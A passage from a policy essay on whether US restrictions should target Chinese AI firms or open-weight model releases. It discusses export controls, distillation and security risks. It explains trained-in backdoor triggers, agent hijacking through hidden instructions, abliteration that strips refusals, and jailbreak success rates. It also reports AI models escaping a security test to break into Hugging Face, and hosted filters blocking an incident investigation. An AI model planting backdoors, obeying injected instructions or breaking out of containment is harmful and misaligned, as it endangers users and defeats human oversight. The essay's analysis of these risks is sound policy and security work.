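# Whether restrictions on AI models should target firms or open-source development

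## What is being restricted, and through whose hands does a model pass?

Governments restrict artificial intelligence (AI) models by limiting who may publish, sell, host or use them. Much of the present argument concerns models from China. Several Chinese companies train models that come close to the best American ones and post them online for anyone to download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American businesses, from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive. If the American government wants to reduce this adoption, it can act against the Chinese companies, against published models regardless of who made them, or against the businesses, many of them American, that store the models and run them for customers.

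In July 2026 the Trump administration chose among these, at least in words. It accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of copying an American model, raised the prospect of sanctions, and in the same week defended open models in general. That position assumes a government can penalize the company and leave the open model available. Whether it can depends a good deal on what a model physically is and how many parties handle it between the company that trained it and the person who uses it.

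### Weights, API access and distillation

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively small amount of code that runs them. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts its training text well, and later until it answers questions and carries out tasks as its developer wants. Anyone with the weights and the code has the working model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model behind the July dispute, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the weights are stored in a four-bit format, or half a byte each, which would come to about 1.4 terabytes. The download was 1.56 terabytes on the day it appeared, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, which is small enough to fit on an ordinary external hard disk.

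A developer can let outsiders use a model without giving them the file that contains its weights. With access through an API (application programming interface), a customer sends a request over the internet to a computer that the developer controls, and that computer sends back an answer. The developer knows which account is asking, charges by the token (a word or a piece of one), and can turn a customer away or withdraw the model altogether. Developers lose control once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. They can no longer track who uses the model, charge for each use or withdraw it, because anyone can copy the file, run it, study it and change it.

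K3 went through both stages within a fortnight. On 16 July, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced that the model was available through the company's own apps and API, and promised the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted the same day that outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves until the weights were released. For those eleven days K3 was an online service from a single foreign company, so a rule that cut off Moonshot would have cut off K3. That stopped being true when Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

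People often call such models "open source", but the term is loose. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for download, with or without the training data and training code. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, used "open source" and reported a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence. However, the model card lists Moonshot's own Kimi K3 License, and Willison observes that Moonshot's materials consistently use the term "open weight". The Kimi K3 License restricts commercial use, which no open-source licence would do. A business that sells K3 as a service, and whose group has taken in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before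 making any commercial use of the model.

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The would-be copier sends many questions to a strong teacher model and trains its own model to give similar answers. WDEZ (2026) describes the usual motive as cost, since learning from an expensive model is cheaper than repeating the work behind it. Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026) describes the student as copying the teacher's "inner workings", but this overstates distillation through an API, where the student learns from the teacher's answers and never receives its weights. A company that keeps its weights private can therefore still lose something through its API, which is why developers ban the practice in their terms of use. Developers also routinely distil their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions.

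### From Moonshot to the user

Moonshot, founded in 2023, trained K3 and set the terms of its licence. It also sells K3 directly, but lacks the computers to serve everyone who wants it. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch. Publishing the weights lets others meet the demand that Moonshot cannot.

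The weights were posted on Hugging Face, the best-known model repository, run by an American company of the same name. A repository stores and distributes weights but need not run the model. It is also replaceable. The K3 model card links to ModelScope, a repository that Alibaba runs in China, and anyone who has downloaded the weights could post them elsewhere.

Running K3 requires far more hardware than storing it. For each token, the model selects 16 of its 896 component networks, or "experts", so it uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time. The rest must stay in fast memory because the next token may require them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 closely linked accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A bank or university with that much hardware can run K3 on its own premises, and Dell lists K3 in a catalogue on Hugging Face as compatible with one of its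 servers. Others will rent machines from a cloud provider, install K3 on them and use it privately. The provider sells them computing time and may not know which model they are running.

An inference provider runs K3 on machines it owns or rents and charges customers for the answers, so it knows which model it is running. On the day of the release, Willison found seven such providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A company can be both a cloud provider and an inference provider. Amazon Web Services, for example, rents out bare machines and also sells answers from models it hosts.

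Moonshot's licence condition applies at this step. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and reckons that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. With earlier Kimi models, a provider could download the file and start selling without an agreement. With K3, a provider whose group exceeds the threshold must first sign an agreement with Moonshot, which gives a regulator a contract it could prohibit.

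Companies then build models into applications. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on an earlier Kimi model, according to Slashdot, and Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. This stage worries the House Homeland Security Committee most, because a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any label of origin. An Airbnb customer trying to change a booking may never have heard of Qwen and has no way of telling that it wrote the reply.

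Contact with Moonshot varies widely along this chain. A subscriber to its app pays it directly, a large inference provider signs an agreement with it, and a company that runs K3 for its own staff accepts a licence text and pays nothing. The Cursor user has no dealings with Moonshot. A model small enough for a laptop could spread almost entirely through channels that involve no contact with its developer. K3 is too large to spread that way, and most people who use it will probably do so through a host, so hosts matter more to this debate than the word "download" suggests.

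### Which way a rule points, and what it attaches to

Outbound rules, usually export controls, keep a country's own models away from foreigners. The United States applied an export control to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, in June 2026. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the restriction forced the company to halt for two weeks before it received limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. China has reportedly considered similar limits on overseas access to its most advanced models. Inbound rules keep foreign models out of the domestic market or out of government offices. Controls on the sale of advanced chips to China are also outbound, but they affect models only through the developers who need the chips.

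An outbound rule on open weights has to take effect before publication, because the weights can't be withheld afterwards. An inbound rule usually comes too late to stop them at the border. K3's weights went up on an American repository on 27 July, while officials in Washington were still debating what to do about the model, so any rule made after that date has to apply to what Americans do with their copies.

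A firm-based rule, whatever its direction, targets a company because of who it is, who owns it or where it has its headquarters, and limits what others may do with that company. One example is the Entity List, kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Exporters need a licence to send a listed party anything that the US Export Administration Regulations cover. Another example is the Treasury's blocking sanctions, which freeze a party's property and bar Americans from dealing with it. A firm-based rule against Moonshot would have applied even if the company had never published any model weights.

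A release-based rule applies to a model because its weights are published. It would treat K3 and Google's Gemma, an American open-weight family, alike, and would not affect closed models from either country. Exemptions can also be release-based, and the White House adopted one in August 2026. Its voluntary framework for reviewing powerful new models covers closed ones and, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), provides that nothing in it should count as a restriction on open models after release.

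A capability-based rule restricts models according to what they can do, typically as measured by tests, and applies to any maker and any form of release. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for such controls on 27 July while opposing a blanket ban. Which models the rule restricts depends on its threshold. British and American government testers jointly evaluated K3's skill at cyberattacks in July and found it well below other frontier models, so a threshold near the frontier would not have restricted it. Two months later an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release as too dangerous, so the same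 threshold might well have restricted Zhipu's model.

Actual proposals combine these types. A ban on Chinese open-weight models, for example, depends on both nationality and how a model is released, so it would not cover closed Chinese models or open American ones. The statements of July 2026 added a third criterion, the firm's conduct.

### The American debate, 2025 to 2026

The Trump administration first considered restrictions in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four:

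- Entity List designations for several Chinese AI developers
- a security advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office, to discourage American companies from using their models
- an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- Commerce Department rules that would have used the department's powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open models

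Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. The account relies on unnamed sources close to the administration. One source describes leading American developers or their allies, who have an interest in the outcome, coming back every three to five months with a new idea for banning open models.

Over the first half of 2026, the administration's complaint shifted from the use of Chinese models to how Chinese firms had made them. OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling their models on a large scale. In April the White House repeated the accusation in a memo, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the State Department told its diplomats to publicise the accusation abroad. Action against companies was uneven. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba and others to its list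 of Chinese military companies (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). The same month, Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other firms to the Entity List, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing.

K3 arrived a month later and revived the ideas of 2025. Some of the officials who had blocked them, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by then. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that if overseas models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them" (Quartz, 2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model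 to develop K3. China's commerce ministry flatly rejected the charge (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). Kratsios stressed that the United States supports open-weight models and that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, and said his objection was to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation".

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* described this as a possible basis for acting against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models. Within the week, Bessent went from talking on television about sanctioning models to writing on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese firms that cross the line into theft. Sanctions law has no obvious way to target models, since it applies to people, companies, governments and their property. Neither official explained what would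 happen to a model already on Hugging Face if its developer were punished.

Companies quickly objected, including to restrictions that had not been threatened in the statements. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already told Axios that the United States should not ban such models, according to Fortune (2026). On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and others published a letter defending models that anyone can download and run independently. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were at the same time lobbying privately for limits on Chinese open models. It also says that the White House then preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban.

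According to a later New York Times account, summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the administration retreated. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spent weeks on the question. Five current and former government and industry officials told the paper that the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with those makers. After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money. Diplomacy probably contributed to the retreat too, since industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's planned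 September visit.

One of the four abandoned measures, an advisory, came back in altered form. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's trading name). The 2025 advisory would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models. The new one explains how those developers extracted answers from American models and how to stop them. In mid-October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reported that no Entity List action over distillation had followed.

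Most of the new activity in November targeted points in the chain other than the published model. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American chips, which The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* lists among the measures now putting pressure on Chinese developers. The Treasury and Kratsios's office discussed requiring American companies that use Chinese models to disclose this on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) calls this a "name and shame" approach. The burden would fall on businesses like Airbnb, which did not train or publish the model. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

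The Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List on 24 November. One is Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and the other six have ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre business. Alibaba develops Qwen, so this listing comes closer to a model developer than any other since K3, but the grounds for it are unrelated to models. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule as citing a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips, and notes that the rule does not assert that any diversion took place. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips and says it will fight the listing, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026).

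As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Moonshot or DeepSeek had been added to the US Entity List or sanctioned. Zhipu, however, is on the list, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called Zhipu's latest model the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date.

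## Which dangers come from the developer, and which from the published weights?

People who want to restrict Chinese models cite many dangers, and punishing the developer would address only some of them. A company in Ohio could download K3's weights, run them on its own machines for its own staff, and never pay or contact Moonshot. The dangers that remain in this case come from the weights or from what people do with them, while those that disappear come from Moonshot's control of its service.

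| Danger | Does it remain on a domestic host with no link to the developer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| User data reaching a foreign state | No, with one exception | Prompts stay with the host, though an agent with internet access can still leak them |
| Remote manipulation of a service | No | The developer cannot alter or switch off a downloaded copy |
| Hidden backdoors | Yes | Training puts them in the weights |
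| Insecure code | Yes | The same weights write the same code on any machine |
| Political slant | Yes | It is in the weights, though a host can try to train it out |
| Misuse for cyber or biological attack | Yes | Anyone can copy the weights and remove the refusals |
| Revenue and influence for a rival state | Revenue mostly no, influence yes | Payment depends on the licence, influence on how many people use the model |
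| Displacement of domestic developers | Yes | Customers choose a model for its price and quality, wherever it runs |

Backdoors, insecure code and political slant all come from the developer, who chooses the training data and decides which answers to reward. A firm's identity can therefore be a good reason to distrust its weights. But ending dealings with the firm does not affect copies already running in the United States.

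Much of the evidence comes from tests that resemble the Ohio case. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the US Commerce Department, downloaded the weights of Zhipu's model from Hugging Face and ran them on the office's own cloud servers instead of using Zhipu's API. The office also used local copies in its 2025 tests of DeepSeek, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. These results describe the weights, since no service in China was involved.

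### What a domestic host prevents

A person who types into Moonshot's app sends the text to Moonshot, a company that answers to the Chinese authorities. When a company in Ohio runs the published weights on its own machines, the text stays there, because the weights are a file of numbers and cannot open a network connection. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues for restrictions on Chinese models, accepts this point but warns that Chinese systems may process millions of fragments of proprietary American code each day, because the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu's models. Whether any of that code leaves the country depends on whose machines process it, which the article does not specify.

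The exception in the table concerns agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and a web browser. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in a message or document that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them. When CAISI tried this on DeepSeek's models in a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The attacker needs no connection with the developer.

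Remote manipulation means that a developer changes what its service does after customers have come to rely on it. Moonshot could alter the model behind its API overnight, give certain accounts worse answers, or cut them off. It can do none of this to a downloaded copy. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts among the advantages of open weights that users can build on a model the provider cannot change or shut down. But this protection lasts only until the next upgrade. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and a host that switches to it is trusting a new file from the same firm, though it can test the file first and keep the old one if it doesn't like the results.

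### What training leaves in the weights

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model has been trained to show only when its input contains a certain trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a customer's name. For example, a developer could train a coding model to leave a flaw in any program it writes for a particular shipyard. Anyone who downloaded the model would also get the backdoor. If the model ran on a domestic host, the developer could not send the trigger through its own service. It would have to wait for the trigger to appear in a user's text or plant it somewhere the model was likely to read, such as a web page.

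Just Security lists backdoors among the things that testers can measure, which seems too confident. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers the way a programmer reads source code, so testers mostly have to give the model inputs and check its outputs, and a backdoor has no visible effect until an input contains its trigger. A test by the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike gives some idea of what this kind of testing can find.

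CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks. Researchers repeated each task under 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Tibet or a cybersecurity company in Taiwan, and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The descriptions had no bearing on the code. A second language model scored each program for security flaws and agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85.

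R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative increase, equivalent to about eight percentage points. R1 wrote 250 programs for each description, so the difference is about 20 extra flawed programs, and one difference of that size among 120 comparisons could be due to chance. CrowdStrike says that several descriptions had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons.

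Two further results make chance a less likely explanation. The harmful descriptions clustered around the Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all topics that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of those refusals, the model's visible reasoning contained a full plan for the program, but it answered only that it could not help. The refusals had to come from training, since CrowdStrike ran the weights with no filter around them.

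CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek set out to produce insecure code. It thinks training in official Chinese values may have taught R1 to associate these groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. The test did not uncover deliberate sabotage, but it did find that the weights produce less secure code for some customers than for others, and a company in Ohio running them would get the same results. The effect also appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so starting from an American base model does not necessarily prevent it.

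The researchers found the effect because they knew what to test for. They write that political biases were to some extent "easy to anticipate and thus prove". A saboteur would pick a trigger that nobody would think of trying. Open weights help testers, who can run as many trials as their hardware allows without the developer knowing, and can examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. But tests that find no backdoor only make one less likely and don't rule it out.

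Political slant is easier to measure because the questions are obvious. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, and found that its models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 with a larger set of questions, its answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. According to Just Security, CAISI has found the slant deepening with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages, but the Kimi result seems to conflict with that. The problem is probably small for a coding assistant used in English, while a company that answers Chinese-speaking customers has more reason to worry.

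Susceptibility to hijacking also comes with the weights, but it varies among Chinese models. A September 2025 evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Ten months later, the office that ran it reported a much better result for GLM-5.2. Its testers tried the most effective of 31 published attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and never hijacked the model. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against an automated system that kept devising new attacks, though not as long as closed American models. A rule that treated Chinese origin as a sign of poor security would have been right about DeepSeek's model but wrong about GLM-5.2.

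### Cyber and biological misuse

Unlike the preceding dangers, which harm the people who use a model, misuse harms other people. Someone who wants to misuse a model may well prefer one that no developer monitors.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most careful public measurement of K3. It appeared four days before Moonshot published the weights, so the testers presumably used K3 as a hosted service, and they report that the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, while the strongest models reached it on an average of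 20 flaws.

The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to between 28 and 29. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network was easy to attack because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a way in that its designers had left on purpose. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

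The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. It refused none of ten exploit-building tasks, which did not state a malicious purpose. The non-profit SaferAI also got no refusals from it on offensive cyber tasks or on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the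 answers were correct, so this is stronger evidence that the model will answer such questions than that it can answer them correctly.

These refusal rates matter less than they would for a closed model, because anyone with the weights can edit them so that the model no longer refuses, a technique known as abliteration. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Abliteration also works on American open-weight models. A closed developer can put filters around its model and ban accounts, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't face those filters. A domestic inference provider could screen requests too, but the attacker would switch to another provider or rent machines to run the model.

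By autumn, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) at Epoch AI, which does not sell models, gave a more concrete example in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Firefox's programmers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw while users are still exposed. The researchers had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases, and it produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each.

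None of this depends on the model being Chinese. In a statement that Anthropic published in July, Dario Amodei wrote that open weights can present a higher risk of misuse than closed models, wherever they come from. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about this, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". That seems right, because a criminal with the same file would ignore a ban that the company in Ohio would obey.

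### Inspection, local control and the Hugging Face intrusion

The same lack of outside control is also useful to defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. OpenAI models had broken out of a security test and into Hugging Face's systems, using a rigged dataset that ran commands on one of its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, describes more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The company's security team wanted to use a language model to go through them.

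The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs. Analysing the attack required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) says only that the blocked model came from a leading American AI company, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and reconstructed the sequence of events in hours instead of the usual days. The attack data, including stolen passwords and keys, stayed on the company's systems.

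Hugging Face distributes open models, so it had an interest in publicising the story, but its conclusion was modest. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It needed a strong model that it controlled and that would not refuse. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. GLM-5.2 is Chinese, but an equally good American model would have worked as well.

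GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it would work with exploit code when nobody had stated a malicious purpose. CAISI had recorded the same behaviour as a weakness a week earlier. A developer that trained its open model to refuse all such work would hinder honest investigators, but a determined attacker could remove the refusals.

Amodei disputes the more general claim, made in the July industry letter, that wide access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with ordinary materials, while vaccines and other defences take years. Amodei and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), which recounts the Hugging Face episode, both oppose a ban on Chinese models and favour safety tests that apply to American and Chinese models alike.

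### How far open models trail closed ones

How much an open model adds to these dangers, or to a defender's options, depends on how far it lags behind the models people can already use through an API. Estimates of this lag range from about two months to ten months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month before. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a single figure can make the gap look smaller or larger than it usually is. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models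 by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of four months on Epoch AI's own index for the first months of 2026.

The lag is longer for cyberattack skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported in October that GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models.

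The choice of tests explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. CAISI (2026) found a similar gap with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but was about eight months behind on the set CAISI had fixed in advance, which included unpublished tests.

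These comparisons use closed models that outsiders can test. Laboratories may have reached the same level earlier in private, as Raschka points out, so the gap between open models and the best model in existence is probably larger than the measured one.

The lag gives cyber defenders a head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in the spring, and Fasano and colleagues say the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. A rule against Moonshot or Zhipu could lengthen the next head start if it slowed their training, but it could not restore this one, because the weights of GLM-5.3 are already public.

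### Money, influence and competition

The company in Ohio pays Moonshot nothing, but a commercial host may have to pay, because K3's licence requires larger hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot. Direct revenue to Moonshot is therefore a danger that comes from dealing with the developer, and a government can reduce it by forbidding those dealings.

So far the sums are small. CAISI puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million, though it has doubled every year since 2022. Zhipu's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, so investors evidently expect its sales to grow a lot. Free downloads may help it meet those expectations by making its models familiar to programmers, some of whom will later pay for the hosted version. Cutting off payments from American hosts would not remove this benefit.

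Influence is harder to measure. CAISI reported in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Other Chinese models have been downloaded much less. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Download counts are a rough guide, since a single inference provider can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

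Just Security's case for restrictions is that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers as they spread among American firms. Williams (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies worries more broadly, in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. CAISI's cost figures suggest that any price advantage is recent. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

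Domestic hosting probably makes the displacement of American models worse. A bank that would never send its documents to Beijing may be willing to run K3 on its own servers, so each danger that domestic hosting removes gives the bank less reason to buy an American model. For a customer that insists on open weights, the best American choice in early December was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had been public for two days. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro.

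## Can export controls reach a model that anyone can download?

Export controls generally cannot reach a model that anyone can download. Once a developer posts a model's weights publicly, the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover them, and nobody needs a licence under those rules to send them to China or anywhere else. China's draft controls of October 2026 also exclude technology that is already public. Both governments can still control weights that a developer keeps private, so the harder question is what they can do just before a developer publishes.

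### How an exporter works through the EAR

An exporter first has to determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR." Section 734.3 starts with everything located in the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. It adds foreign goods that contain enough controlled American parts, and some foreign goods made with American technology. In the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), this last group includes certain products of a foreign factory if a major component of the factory was made with such technology. Moonshot trained K3 in China, but a copy of its weights on an American server is an item in the United States.

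The same section then excludes weapons that only the State Department controls, published technology and software, the results of fundamental research and the contents of patents. If an item is excluded, the inquiry ends there. Otherwise, the exporter looks it up on the Commerce Control List, where its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) determines which destinations need a licence. Finally, the exporter checks who will receive the item and what they will do with it. The Entity List applies at this step.

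Zhipu is on the Entity List, so Google would need a licence to send it an unpublished Gemma model. But Zhipu can download the published Gemma models from Hugging Face without anyone breaking the EAR, because published weights are excluded before the check on recipients.

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website, putting it in a public library, handing it out at an open conference and selling it by subscription to anyone who wants to buy all count. The definition applies however useful or dangerous the material is, with two exceptions for encryption and guns.

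Weights on Hugging Face seem to fit this definition easily, but the terms of the release matter. K3's licence requires an agreement with large hosts that limits what they may do with the file. That agreement does not by itself stop anyone from passing the file on, so K3 probably counts as published. A developer that gave its weights only to approved researchers, and forbade them to share the file, would not have published it. Meta did roughly this with its first Llama model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. It is unclear whether a leaked model counts as published, since the person who posts it has no right to lift the owner's restrictions.

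### Encryption, printed guns and free speech

The two exceptions keep some files under export control even after they have appeared on the internet. The encryption exception is left over from a long dispute in the 1990s.

Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption as a weapon. In 1994 it told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export a cryptography textbook with code printed in the back, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. The disk would have saved the recipient from typing the code in.

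Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that source code was speech, because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to one another. Requiring a licence was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication, which American courts accept only with strict safeguards. The licensing rules, which the Commerce Department had by then taken over, gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision, and gave applicants no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court.

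Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department would let him export the chapter of his textbook that contained a program, but not the same program in electronic form. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. But because code also makes a computer do things, the court said the government may regulate it for an important enough reason, as long as the regulation restricts speech no more than necessary.

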